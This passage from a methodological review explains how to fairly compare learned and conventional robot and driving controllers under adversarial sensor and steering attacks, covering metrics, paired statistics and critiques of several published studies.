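Collisions and freezes need separate counts because they differ in severity and because a freeze can prevent a collision. A robot that freezes 2 m into a 10 m scene can't hit anything in the remaining 8 m, so an attack that freezes a planner early also lowers its collision rate. Suppose that in the illustrative example, under a moderate attack, the policy collides in 14 of the 200 scenes and freezes in another 14, while the planner freezes in 36 and never collides. The policy has the higher success rate, but the planner's failures are less severe in total if a collision is more than about 1.6 times as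 bad as a freeze.

The tester has to check each stop against the true map before counting it as a freeze, because the robot is right to stop in front of a gap that really is too narrow.

An attack that makes a system fail the hard scenes can lower its average travel time. As when matching speeds, the tester should compare times only on scenes that both systems complete, but here both systems must complete them with and without the attack.

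Success weighted by path length combines success and efficiency in one score:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

N is the number of runs, S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest safe route, and p_i is the distance the robot drove. A run scores 0 whether the robot crashes or freezes. A robot that drives 10.4 m to complete a 10 m route scores 0.96 for that run, whatever its speed. A robot that takes the shortest route scores 1, even if it clears an obstacle by only 1 cm.

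### True and perceived clearance

Least true clearance reveals near misses that a collision count leaves out. It must be measured by the simulator or an external tracking system, because the attack may have corrupted the robot's own distance measurements. The scene also limits clearance, so the tester should compare it scene by scene. In the illustrative example, no robot can pass through a 0.9 m gap with more than 0.25 m on its closer side. Positions recorded every 0.2 seconds are 10 cm apart at 0.5 m/s, which is too coarse to measure clearances of a few centimetres unless the tester interpolates between them.

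*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) compares a drone's true clearance with the clearance it perceives. The simulated drone flies to a goal among moving aircraft, using satellite navigation for its own position and the other aircraft's broadcasts for theirs. One attack shifts the drone's reported position away from the nearest aircraft by up to 8 m, so the drone seems to have more room than it does. The attack starts only when the drone is close to an aircraft and builds up gradually, to avoid detection.

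The drone could usually still reach its goal under this attack, so the success rate revealed little. Panda and colleagues instead measured:

divergence = least perceived clearance − least true clearance

They hardened their own policy in stages, against increasingly large changes to its observations. It had the smallest divergence at every traffic density, although the paper shows this only in a plot. They conclude that the policy represents the risk more accurately. But the attack is strongest close to an aircraft, so a small divergence may only mean that the drone kept its distance or passed by quickly. Their policy also reached the goal in the fewest steps, with a median up to 22% below that of the best hardened alternative.

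Divergence is also a poor measure of safety. A robot that hits a box while perceiving 0.1 m of clearance has a divergence of 0.1 m. One that passes the box at 1 m while perceiving 1.5 m has a divergence of 0.5 m, although it was never in danger. Divergence is useful for checking that the attack misled the robot, but safety comparisons should use true clearance.

In a second test, the attack added a constant error to the drone's position throughout the flight. Panda and colleagues' policy succeeded in about 99 to 100% of flights, compared with 20 to 24% for the best hardened alternative. The unhardened policy was in between. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached its goal within 500 steps, even if it came too close to another aircraft on the way (a conflict). Panda and colleagues warn against treating the success rate as a measure of safety, and they counted conflicts only for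 versions of their own policy. They also appear to have chosen the final version based on its conflicts under a constant position error, so this attack was not entirely new to it.

### Distance from a reference path

Deviation from a reference path is easy to compute, but it can rank a crash above a safe detour. Suppose the reference is a straight 10 m path through a gap at its midpoint, driven at 0.5 m/s. The table shows three possible runs under attack. The third column gives the deviation from the nearest point on the path, and the fourth gives the deviation from the point that a robot following the path would have reached at the same moment.

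| Run (illustrative) | Result | Average distance from the path | Average distance from the expected position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops just before the gap | Freeze | 0 m | 1.25 m |
| Robot hits the edge of the gap, ending the recording | Collision | Under 0.25 m | Under 0.25 m |
| Robot detours through another gap, 1.5 m to the side | Success | 0.75 m | About 0.8 m |

The only successful run has the largest deviation in the third column, and the collision beats it in both.

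The measure also favours any system built to follow the reference. If the reference is the global planner's route, the dynamic-window planner has an advantage, because its cost function penalizes distance from that route. A recording of a human driver instead favours a network trained to imitate that driver.

Studies of driving networks commonly report two versions of this measure. If p_k is the reference position at step k, q_k the predicted position and H the number of steps, they are:

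average displacement error = (1/H) · Σ ‖q_k − p_k‖

final displacement error = ‖q_H − p_H‖

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used both to compare three networks at three road crossings in Ingolstadt. Each network received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 steps. The first was a plain network with two hidden layers, and the second was a transformer. The third had the same layers as the first but was also rewarded in training for producing paths that a separate network couldn't distinguish from recorded ones. All three ran in real time on a test car, but the car didn't follow their predictions.

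The attacker could change each of the 97 numbers by up to 0.05 in its own unit, such as 5 cm for a distance. This alters the car's processed description of the scene, not the sensor readings. The table gives final displacement errors in metres, without an attack and under ten-step PGD.

| Network | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.05 → 5.30 | 0.06 → 7.99 | 0.06 → 5.88 | 6.39 |
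| Transformer | 0.05 → 6.80 | 0.05 → 5.36 | 0.08 → 6.81 | 6.32 |
| Adversarial imitation | 0.05 → 5.85 | 0.05 → 7.97 | 0.06 → 5.27 | 6.36 |

Average displacement errors were at most 0.064 m without an attack and 3.2 to 3.9 m under PGD. Mohan and colleagues conclude that networks with similar clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. This is true at each crossing; at the second, for example, the transformer's final error was about 2.6 m smaller than those of the other two networks. But a different network did best at each crossing, and the networks' averages over all three crossings differ by only 7 cm. The paper describes the plain network as the worst affected by PGD, although it did best at the first crossing. The paper reports no intervals or repeated training runs, so the results don't show that any of the networks is more robust in general.

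The strength of the attack also mattered. Under FGSM, which takes only one step, eight of the nine final errors were between 1.89 and 1.93 m, so testing with FGSM alone would have shown almost no difference between the networks.

### Why open-loop error does not predict crashes

An 8 m error in that study doesn't mean the car would have crashed. Displacement error ignores direction, so a predicted path that ends 8 m too far back in the same lane counts as much as one that ends 8 m to the side. In closed loop, the car would also follow only the start of each path before switching to a new prediction, which might correct the error. The attack was designed to increase displacement, so a different attack might cause more crashes with smaller errors.

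Open-loop error would also be an unfair way to add a classical planner to the comparison. A planner that drives safely but 5 km/h slower than the recorded driver is 2.8 m behind after two seconds, which is a larger error than FGSM caused in most of the tests.

### Counting only avoidable crashes

A crash is evidence against a system only if a better one could have avoided it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this condition in their tests of driving planners in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They take an ordinary traffic scene and alter the path of another road user, for example by making a car brake hard or cut in front of the tested car. They count a scenario as avoidable if the tested car can continue unchanged until 0.6 seconds after the manoeuvre becomes observable, and then escape without leaving the road or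 hitting anyone. They don't count collisions in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind.

An escape route computed with full knowledge of the other car's future path might be impossible for a real driver to find. Zeng and colleagues therefore also checked a simpler response, in which the tested car only brakes in its lane after the delay. This response prevented a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from their main comparison of generation methods, with braking of at most 2.0 m/s².

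The planners then ran in closed loop on 100 avoidable scenarios from each of two data sources, and on the same scenes without the alteration. A run failed if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area. Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner are learned, while the reactive planner is conventional and was included for reference.

| Data source | Planner | Failures, altered scenes | Failures, original scenes | Increase in percentage points, with 95% interval |
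|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 6% | 0% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 17% | 2% | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 13% | 3% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 18% | 4% | 15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 8% | 1% | 7 (2 to 12) |

All five intervals are above zero, which is good evidence that the alterations made each planner worse. The table is much weaker evidence for ranking the planners, because the CommonRoad intervals overlap and the reactive planner ran in a different simulation framework. On CommonRoad, Diffusion Planner also supplied the tested car's original path, and Zeng and colleagues dropped every scene where that path led to a crash or left the road. This helps explain Diffusion Planner's low failure rate on the original scenes. When another planner supplied the path, the increases for the two learned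 planners were 7 and 18 points instead of 10 and 15.

The disturbance in these tests is a real vehicle, and the planners know where it is. Under a sensor attack, a failure is avoidable only if a controller can find the escape from the altered readings alone, because the attack can remove information that every controller needs. If either system completes a scene under all the attacks, that is reasonable evidence that failure in that scene was avoidable.

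### Failure level and degradation

The next figures for the illustrative example keep the 30% and 22% failure rates that the tailored attacks found, but the two systems now differ in clean performance. "Half budget" means the attacker may change each reading by half as much.

| Attack budget (illustrative) | Policy, failures | Planner, failures | Policy, degradation | Planner, degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
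| None | 4% | 16% | | |
| Half | 14% | 18% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Full | 30% | 22% | 26 points | 6 points |

At half budget, the policy fails less often than the planner but has degraded five times as much. A buyer who expects attacks of this size should prefer the policy if all failures are equally serious. A buyer deciding whether to pay for better-protected sensors should look at the degradation, because the protection could prevent up to that many failures, which is 10 in every 100 scenes for the policy and 2 for the planner.

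Reporting only one of these figures can mislead. The failure rate at half budget makes the policy look more resistant to attack, although its lead comes entirely from its clean performance. Degradation alone makes systems that already fail often look better, because they have fewer successes to lose. Attack strength also matters, because if failures rise linearly between the half and full budgets, the planner becomes the better choice at about two thirds of the full budget.

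### Testing the difference scene by scene

At full budget the policy fails in 8 percentage points more of the scenes, but a different set of 200 scenes would give a somewhat different result. To estimate how different, the tester needs the outcome of both systems in each scene:

| Full budget (illustrative) | Planner fails | Planner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy fails | 24 | 36 |
| Policy succeeds | 20 | 120 |

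The tester scores a scene +1 if it defeats only the policy, −1 if it defeats only the planner and 0 otherwise. The mean score is (36 − 20) / 200 = 0.08, which is the 8-point difference. Its 95% interval follows from the variation between scenes:

variance = (36 + 20 − 200 × 0.08²) / 199 = 0.275

standard error = √(0.275 / 200) = 0.0371

interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0371 = 0.007 to 0.153

The policy's failure rate is therefore between about 0.7 and 15.3 points higher. If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of scenes, the calculation would have been:

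standard error = √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 199) = 0.0438

interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0438 = −0.006 to 0.166

The unpaired interval, from about −0.6 to 16.6 points, includes zero. The paired interval is narrower because the two systems tend to fail in the same scenes, and pairing removes the variation that comes from some scenes being hard for both. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail in about 13 scenes instead of 24.

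McNemar's test uses the same idea and considers only the 56 scenes where only one system failed. If both systems were equally robust, the policy and the planner would be equally likely to fail in each of these scenes, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 20 would occur about 4.4% of the time. Removing the 24 scenes where both failed, in case those failures were unavoidable, would raise the difference to 9.1 points but leave this probability unchanged.

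Failure rates alone are not enough to calculate a paired interval. At half budget, the policy fails in 28 scenes and the planner in 36. If the planner also fails in all 28 scenes where the policy fails, the interval for the 4-point difference runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points. If the two never fail in the same scene, it runs from −3.8 to 11.8. A paper should therefore report the outcome of every scene, or at least a table like the one above.

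Degradation needs a separate test. Making no change is one of the attacks the budget allows, so a scene that a system fails without an attack also counts as a failure under attack. At full budget, the policy therefore fails 52 scenes that it completed without an attack, and the planner fails 12. If both systems share 5 of these new failures, 47 are unique to the policy and 7 to the planner. The same calculation gives a difference in degradation of 20 points, with an interval from 13.3 to 26.7. The evidence that the policy has degraded more than the planner is much stronger than the evidence that it now fails more often.

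A test on 200 scenes has a little under a 60% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points if the systems disagree in 28% of scenes. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 340 scenes. The tester should fix the number of scenes in advance, because adding scenes until the interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely.

### Repeated runs

Wheel slip, sensor noise or random sampling in a planner can make a system succeed on one run and fail on the next in the same scene. Repeating each run gives a better estimate for that scene, but it doesn't add new scenes. Suppose the tester runs each of the 200 scenes four times and treats the results as 800 independent scenes. The standard error would halve, and the interval for the 8-point difference would shrink to between 4.4 and 11.6 points, even if both systems were fully deterministic and the three extra runs added no information.

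Zeng and colleagues avoid this mistake. They ran each learned planner four times per scenario and averaged those runs before averaging over scenarios. They ran the reactive planner once because it is deterministic. To calculate their intervals, they resampled whole groups of scenarios (such as all those from the same recorded scene or map group) 10,000 times, because scenarios in a group resemble each other.

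Randomness can also make an attack search look more successful than it is. If a robot fails in 2% of runs whatever the attacker does, a search that simulates 500 crossings of a scene will almost certainly include at least one failure. The tester would then wrongly count the scene as successfully attacked. This error makes a system with random behaviour look worse than a deterministic one. To correct it, the tester can replay the most damaging attack from the search many times with new random noise and count only the failures in the replays.

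### Training seeds

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its training data. A random seed fixes these choices, and changing the seed can change the trained policy's failure rate. Suppose the tester in the illustrative example trains five networks, and they fail in 22%, 26%, 30%, 34% and 38% of scenes at full budget. The planner fails in 22%, so a tester who trained only one of these networks could find a difference anywhere from 0 to 16 points.

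A buyer who will install one particular network needs results only for that network, but a researcher who claims that a training method produces fragile policies has to test several networks trained with it. The five networks average 30% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the standard error is 6.3 / √5 = 2.8 points. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives 22.1% to 37.9%. The planner's 22% is just below this interval. The interval covers variation between networks on these 200 scenes, but not variation between scenes. To cover both, the tester can repeatedly resample the networks and scenes together and recalculate the difference each time.

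More test scenes can't substitute for additional training runs. Panda and colleagues flew 100 test episodes in each condition but left training policies with independent seeds to future work. Their results therefore describe the particular policies they trained and may not hold for the training methods in general.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether their scenarios also improve a planner, using three training runs for each data set. Adding the scenarios to Diffusion Planner's training lowered its failure rate on critical scenarios from 36.8% to 34.0%, a difference of 2.8 points (interval 1.0 to 4.2). The interval comes from resampling groups of scenarios, so it gives little indication of how a fourth training run would turn out. They also point out that the test set is biased, because they chose its scenarios partly on the basis that the planner trained without the new data failed them or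 came close to the attacking car. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so almost any other planner would look better on the same scenarios. A tester who picks scenes because one system failed them creates the same bias, and should choose scenes without looking at either system's results.

### Testing several budgets at once

Each extra comparison makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. The tester in the example compares the two systems at three budgets, and each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true difference. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each interval then needs a confidence level of 98.3%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. The paired interval at full budget widens to between −0.9 and 16.9 points, which now includes zero.

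The tester can avoid the correction by naming one budget as the main test before seeing any results. The other budgets still belong in the report, but only to describe how performance changes. The choice has to come first because the example has different winners at half and full budget, so a tester who chose afterwards could support either conclusion.

Zeng and colleagues report many paired intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also show why it is worth testing at more than one severity. In 64 nuScenes scenarios where the car ahead brakes, they made the braking more severe but kept the crash avoidable. Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 13% to 42% and Diffusion Planner's from 8% to 11%, so the gap between them grew from 5 percentage points to 31.

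### Running the comparison

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. Common advice for comparing robot policies is to write down the scenes, measures, main budget and number of runs before testing begins. Zeng and colleagues followed part of this advice by finishing their method before using a fixed rule to select the test cases.

During a day of tests on real robots, batteries run down, the light changes and wheels pick up dust. If the network drives all its runs in the morning and the planner drives in the afternoon, these changes can be mistaken for a difference between the systems. The tester should run both systems in each scene, back to back in random order, and return the obstacles to marked positions each time. Where possible, the person who resets the scene and decides whether the robot touched anything should not know which system is driving.

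## What published comparisons found

Experiments that subjected learned and conventional controllers to the same disturbance have produced opposite results. When an attacker pushed a simulated car's steering, a conventional system handled small pushes better than a learned one but large pushes worse. When robots received false positions for nearby obstacles, two learned planners succeeded three to four times as often as a conventional planner. Both results can be true because the attacks were so different, but both studies have weaknesses that limit what they show about sensor attacks.

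### Pushing a car's steering

In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues attacked two systems that drove the same car in CARLA. The car travelled at 16 m/s on a freeway and had 18 seconds to overtake six cars moving at 6 m/s.

The conventional system was CARLA's built-in Autopilot, which plans waypoints from map information and follows them with PID controllers. The team tuned it by shortening its following distance and letting it overtake in any lane. The learned system was a network trained by reinforcement learning. Its input was a series of wide camera images in which the simulator had labelled each pixel by type, such as road or vehicle. Its reward included a term for following the path the Autopilot's planner would have chosen. Without an attack, the Autopilot passed all six cars and the network passed 5.96 on average,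 and neither collided.

Both systems therefore had privileged information. The network got perfect image labels. The descriptions of the Autopilot mention a map but no sensors, and CARLA's Autopilot normally takes the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator. A camera or LiDAR attack would have had no effect on the Autopilot.

The attack avoided this problem by changing the steering command instead of the sensor readings. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the driving system outputs an adjustment u_t between −1 and 1, and the attacker adds a push δ_t no larger than a budget ε. In a later version of the experiment, the steering then becomes:

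steering_t = 0.1 · (u_t + δ_t) + 0.9 · steering_{t−1}

The second term smooths the steering, so a constant push builds up gradually. If the driving system doesn't correct for it, the steering is off by 10% of δ after one step and 65% of δ after one second. The system can cancel the push with an adjustment of −δ, but this uses up part of its range. At a budget of 0.5 it may need half of its range in one direction, and at 1 it may need all of it.

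The attacker was a second policy trained by reinforcement learning, with its own camera and no access to the driving system's internals. Training rewarded it for side collisions and penalized it for pushing when no car was alongside. "Alongside" meant within 60 degrees of the line pointing straight out from the other car's side. If the lanes are 3.5 m apart, the attacked car stays in that zone for about 12 m of relative travel, or 1.2 seconds at a relative speed of 10 m/s.

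Wu and colleagues tested budgets from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with ten runs at each. They report the results by attack effort, the average push per step.

| 2023 results | Autopilot | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Effort above which most attacks caused a side collision | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Average time to cause a collision | 1.14 s | 0.87 s |
| Shortest time to cause a collision | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

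The Autopilot also stayed closer to the planned path when the attack effort was low. The paper plots these deviations but doesn't list their values. In *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the Autopilot's PID controller, which corrects a heading error as soon as one appears. The network was trained on a mixture of goals and tended to give up precision for speed.

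The attack times are probably the best evidence for the Autopilot. If the other car is alongside for about 1.2 seconds, an attack that needs 1.14 seconds barely fits. The difference in effort is weaker evidence, because it is only one step of 0.1 on the budget scale, with ten runs at each step.

### Larger pushes, and a different winner

Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) revisited the comparison with a third system in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* and found more mixed results. The Autopilot was very robust to small pushes but "highly susceptible" to large ones. The end-to-end network, which again drove from labelled images, was less precise than the Autopilot without an attack and under small pushes, but more resilient to large ones.

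The third system was also a trained network, but instead of images it received eight numbers, including the direction to the next waypoint, the car's speed, and the same three error terms that a PID controller uses. It remained stable under small attacks and got much worse once the attack budget passed a threshold. This pattern is closer to the Autopilot's than to the other network's, which suggests that a controller's input may matter as much as whether it was trained.

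The 2025 conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 one. The 2023 claim that the Autopilot follows the path better was about low-effort attacks, for which both papers report the same result. The two systems' curves appear to cross as attack effort increases, as in the illustrative table of attack budgets.

With a budget of 1, the strongest attack, the camera-guided attacker cut the end-to-end network's driving reward from 345.76 to 55.28, and the car reliably hit the first vehicle it tried to overtake. Most of the damage appeared between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75. The claim that the network is "more resilient to strong attacks" must therefore refer to somewhat smaller budgets or to the study's main measure, deviation from the planned path.

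That measure could favour the network because attacks made the network crash sooner than the Autopilot in the 2023 tests. If a recording stops at the collision, a car that crashes after 0.87 seconds has had less time to leave its path than one that crashes after 1.14 seconds. At low budgets, the measure instead favours the Autopilot, because its own planner produces the path and its PID controller is designed to follow it. Collision rates at each budget are a better basis for ranking the systems.

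The attack budget is one of the better parts of the design. Both systems output the same kind of steering adjustment, with the same smoothing and the same limit, so a push of 0.5 has the same physical meaning for both. It is harder to judge whether the same effort went into attacking each system. Wu and colleagues say that the attacker can train offline on a copy of the system it will target, which implies a separate attacker for each, but the 2023 comparison mentions no separate training run for the Autopilot. If the attacker trained only on the network, part of the Autopilot's advantage could come from facing an attack designed for a different system.

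The 2023 defences were also uneven, because Wu and colleagues hardened only the network. Retraining it under attack improved its path following during attacks but worsened it otherwise. They then kept the original network for normal driving and added a second one for attacks, which avoided that loss but required the car to detect attacks. They first hardened the Autopilot in 2025, by adding a learned correction to its PID controller that switched on only when a detector flagged an attack. This cut path deviation under attack by up to 78%. A conventional system with the right addition can evidently withstand much stronger attacks than the standard Autopilot can.

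### Why steering results don't carry over to sensors

With π for the controller, o for the sensor reading and d for a change to it, the two kinds of attack produce different commands:

steering attack: π(o) + δ

sensor attack: π(o + d)

During a steering attack, the controller still receives the vehicle's true position, so it can measure and correct the error, which PID controllers do well. A sensor attack can falsify that position, and the controller may then accurately follow the false reading.

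Suppose the robot in the illustrative example stays in the middle of the 0.9 m gap by keeping its distances to the left and right edges equal. If an attacker pushes it to the left, the left distance shrinks and the robot steers back. If the attacker instead adds 0.2 m to every reading of the left edge, the robot moves 0.1 m to the left, where the two distances appear equal. Its real clearance on that side falls from 0.25 m to 0.15 m, and a more accurate controller would hold this wrong position more precisely.

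The steering results therefore show how well each system recovers from a disturbance it can observe. This ability also helps after a sensor attack ends, but the results are weak evidence of how either system behaves while its readings are false.

### False positions for moving obstacles

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*, simulated a robot crossing an area with up to 14 moving obstacles. The attack changed the obstacle positions the robot received, as a corrupted sensor or a hacked radio link might, but the robot always knew its own position.

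Every planner received a list of positions and velocities, so this is close to a same-perception comparison. The conventional planner was ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance). For each nearby obstacle, ORCA works out which velocities would lead to a collision, assuming that the obstacle will do half the avoiding. It then solves a small optimization problem to find the best remaining velocity. One of the two learned planners was a network that processes obstacles in order of how dangerous they are. The other was SARL, which learns how much attention to give each obstacle.

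In a "disturbance" attack, the simulator added a random error to each obstacle's position, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. In a "replacement" attack, it replaced the true position with random coordinates from the same distribution. Both attacks began at the fifth time step. The errors were large compared with the distance at which the robot and an obstacle collide, which is 0.6 between their centres.

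The study's main defence, ObsGAN, is a network designed to restore the true positions before the planner uses them. It was trained as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces data and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. The table shows success rates with up to ten obstacles.

| Planner | Disturbance | Replacement | Disturbance, positions restored | Replacement, positions restored |
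|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger-ordered network | 68.3% | 52.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| SARL | 66% | 44.6% | 95% | 95.6% |
| ORCA | 17.2% | 15% | 90.8% | 91% |

Fenghua Wu and colleagues conclude that learning-based methods are more robust to these attacks than conventional ones. The gap is far too large to be chance, at least for these three planners, and poor performance without an attack doesn't explain it. The paper's text gives no attack-free success rate for ORCA, but ORCA succeeded in about 91% of runs when it received restored positions, which were nearly correct, so the false positions caused most of its failures. The danger-ordered network succeeded in 98.8% of runs without an attack. The disturbance lowered its success rate by about 30 points, compared with more than 70 for ORCA.

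The network's failures under attack were almost all collisions, but the paper gives only success rates for ORCA, so it is less clear how the errors affected it. ORCA might have crashed, or it might have frozen because the false positions left it no safe velocity. The paper also doesn't describe any tuning of ORCA, such as a wider safety radius for uncertain positions.

### An attack that one line of arithmetic would stop

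The false positions also had a flaw that an ordinary planner could exploit. The attack changed where the obstacles appeared to be, but left their reported velocities correct. In this simulation, an obstacle keeps a constant velocity during each time step, so its true position follows from the previous step:

p_t = p_{t−1} + v_{t−1} · Δt

Here p is the position, v the velocity and Δt the length of a step. The attack started at the fifth step, so the robot had correct positions from the earlier steps. A planner could have ignored every later position report and still calculated the robot's position correctly.

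ObsGAN receives the previous position and velocity as well as the new report, so it may have learned something close to this formula. Its results fit that explanation. With ObsGAN, the danger-ordered network succeeded in 95.5% of runs without an attack, and in 95.5% and 96.3% under the two attacks, so the false reports apparently made no difference.

The conventional defences in the study did much worse. With a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement, the danger-ordered network scored 69.4% under disturbance. With a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once, it scored 59.6%, below the 68.3% it scored with no defence. Both filters were probably poorly tuned for the attack, because a filter that gave the false reports very little weight should have done far better.

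The comparison of ORCA with the learned planners therefore covers only systems that lack a basic defensive check. It would still matter to someone who owns an unprotected ORCA robot, but it is weak evidence about classical planning in general, because a classical stack can easily include that check.

The attacks were random, and the study's own results show that they were far from the worst possible. When the team drew the errors from wider distributions, the danger-ordered network did better:

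| Source of the errors | Disturbance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, as before | 68.3% | 52.2% |
| Wider normal distribution | 78.2% | 60.3% |
| Any value from −4 to 4, equally likely | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The robot did better under a larger error budget because no attacker was choosing the errors. A larger budget should never help the robot, since an attacker allowed errors of up to 4 could nearly always choose the smaller ones that do more damage. The larger errors probably did less damage because a false obstacle far away is less often in the robot's path. A search for the most harmful errors could lower all the success rates, and nobody knows whether the learned planners would stay ahead.

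### Drones with false sensor readings

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) altered the sensor readings of a simulated four-rotor drone that had to reach a goal position. ARMOR is a learned controller that trains in two stages. In the first, one network is given which sensor is under attack and by how much, and learns a compact description of the drone's real state. In the second, another network learns to produce the same description from only the last 200 sensor-based state estimates. The finished controller uses only the second network, so it isn't given the attack information in flight.

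The team compared it with two other systems under attack. RARL is a learned policy trained against an adversary. The Hybrid Recovery Policy (HRP) uses a learned policy in unsafe situations and a PID controller otherwise. Each table cell gives the share of flights that succeeded, then the share that crashed.

| Sensor and size of the false change | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, drift of 1 to 20 m | 40%, 50% | 82%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
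| Gyroscope, oscillation of 1 to 90 degrees | 32%, 60% | 78%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Accelerometer, oscillation of 0.5 to 1 m/s² | 30%, 50% | 80%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Magnetometer, random error of 10 to 90 degrees | 62%, 15% | 92%, 0% | 94%, 0% |
| Optical flow, random error of 0.1 to 0.5 m/s | 46%, 30% | 83%, 0% | 90%, 0% |

The table includes no purely conventional controller. A PID controller appears on its own only in the tests without an attack, where ARMOR matched the results an earlier paper had published for that controller. HRP is the closest substitute, but a crash could be caused by its learned half, its PID half or the switch between them.

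The two best systems had also trained for attacks, whereas the paper describes no such training for HRP. A fairer comparison for HRP, which has a conventional part, is with the study's plain learned policy, which had no special protection. That policy crashed in every flight under the GPS and gyroscope attacks, while HRP crashed in 50% and 60%, respectively. The results are stronger evidence for the value of preparing for an attack than for any difference between learned and conventional control.

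Training on attacks helps less when the attacker does something the policy wasn't trained for. Dash and colleagues trained both learned systems, RARL and ARMOR, on attacks against one sensor and then attacked a different one. After training only on GPS attacks, RARL succeeded in none of its flights under gyroscope attacks and ARMOR succeeded in 60%. After training only on gyroscope attacks, RARL succeeded in 5% of flights under GPS attacks and ARMOR in 70%. ARMOR generalizes much better, but its success rate was still 17 to 23 percentage points lower than in the table.

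All the attacks followed scripts, such as a steady drift or an oscillation, and no attacker searched for ARMOR's weaknesses. Even so, ARMOR's success rate fell to 80.7% when the GPS error grew slowly over time, compared with 63.2% for RARL and 58.5% for HRP. ARMOR still had no crashes. HRP did better under this stealthy attack than under the ordinary GPS attack, so an attack that is harder to detect isn't always more harmful.

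The task is also narrower than navigation among obstacles. The drone had to reach a point in space, and a flight counted as a success if it ended within 5 m of the goal. An error of 4 m, which this test allows, could easily make a drone hit a wall in a building.

### A dynamic-window planner under noise

The dynamic window approach itself appears in Castellani, Turco and Prattichizzo (2026), in *3D RL-DWA*, but only as part of a hybrid. The robot is a simulated deformable microrobot that has to travel through blood vessels while filling as much of them as it can. It measures the distance to the vessel walls with 15, 25 or 50 laser beams. A network reads these distances, controls the robot's shape and rotation, and sets the weights of a dynamic-window planner, which then picks the robot's velocity by the score:

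G(v) = α · speed + β · steady direction + γ · clearance + ζ · heading to the goal

With 50 beams and no noise, the hybrid completed a median of 99% of its route to destinations it had not trained for. A network that chose every velocity itself completed 46%. A conventional controller that builds a graph of the open space and follows the shortest path through it completed 44%. With 15 or 25 beams, the conventional controller failed completely because it couldn't build a usable graph.

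The team then added random noise to the beams and tested only the hybrid. The noise had a standard deviation of about 5%, 10% or 20% of the average distance. These are the average shares of the route completed:

| Beams | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72.1% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| 25 | 78.4% | 76.2% | 66.8% |
| 50 | 91.6% | 84.3% | 75.8% |

More beams helped at every noise level, probably because independent errors partly cancel out, though errors introduced by an attacker might not. The table has no noise-free row, and the noise-free results are medians instead of averages, so the total degradation from noise is uncertain.

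Castellani and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is robust to sensor noise. The figures support this for moderate noise and 25 or 50 beams, but they don't show that the hybrid is more robust than either of its parts, because the study didn't test the pure network or the graph-based controller with noise. It also didn't include a dynamic-window planner with fixed weights, the obvious baseline for testing whether the network's adjustments help or hurt when the readings are wrong.

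False sensor readings could plausibly undermine the planner that Castellani and colleagues describe as a filter between the learned policy and the robot's movement. Their formula for the velocities the planner may choose includes only the robot's acceleration limits, while the standard method also rejects any velocity from which the robot couldn't brake in time. Clearance affects only the planner's score for each velocity, and the network may set the weight on clearance, γ, anywhere from 0 to 1. If false readings made the network choose a γ near 0, the planner would almost ignore the robot's distance from the walls. A planner with fixed weights doesn't have this weakness, although false readings could still mislead it directly.

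### The comparison that is still missing

Judged by the requirements for a fair test of sensor attacks, each study lacks something different:

| Study | What the attack changed | Conventional system under attack | Same input for both kinds | Did the attack search for weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 and 2025 | Steering command | CARLA Autopilot | No | Yes, but perhaps not separately for each system |
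| Fenghua Wu and colleagues | Obstacle positions | ORCA | Yes | No |
| Dash and colleagues | Readings of five sensors | None, except the PID part of HRP | Not applicable | No |
| Castellani and colleagues | Laser distances | None, except inside the hybrid | Not applicable | No |

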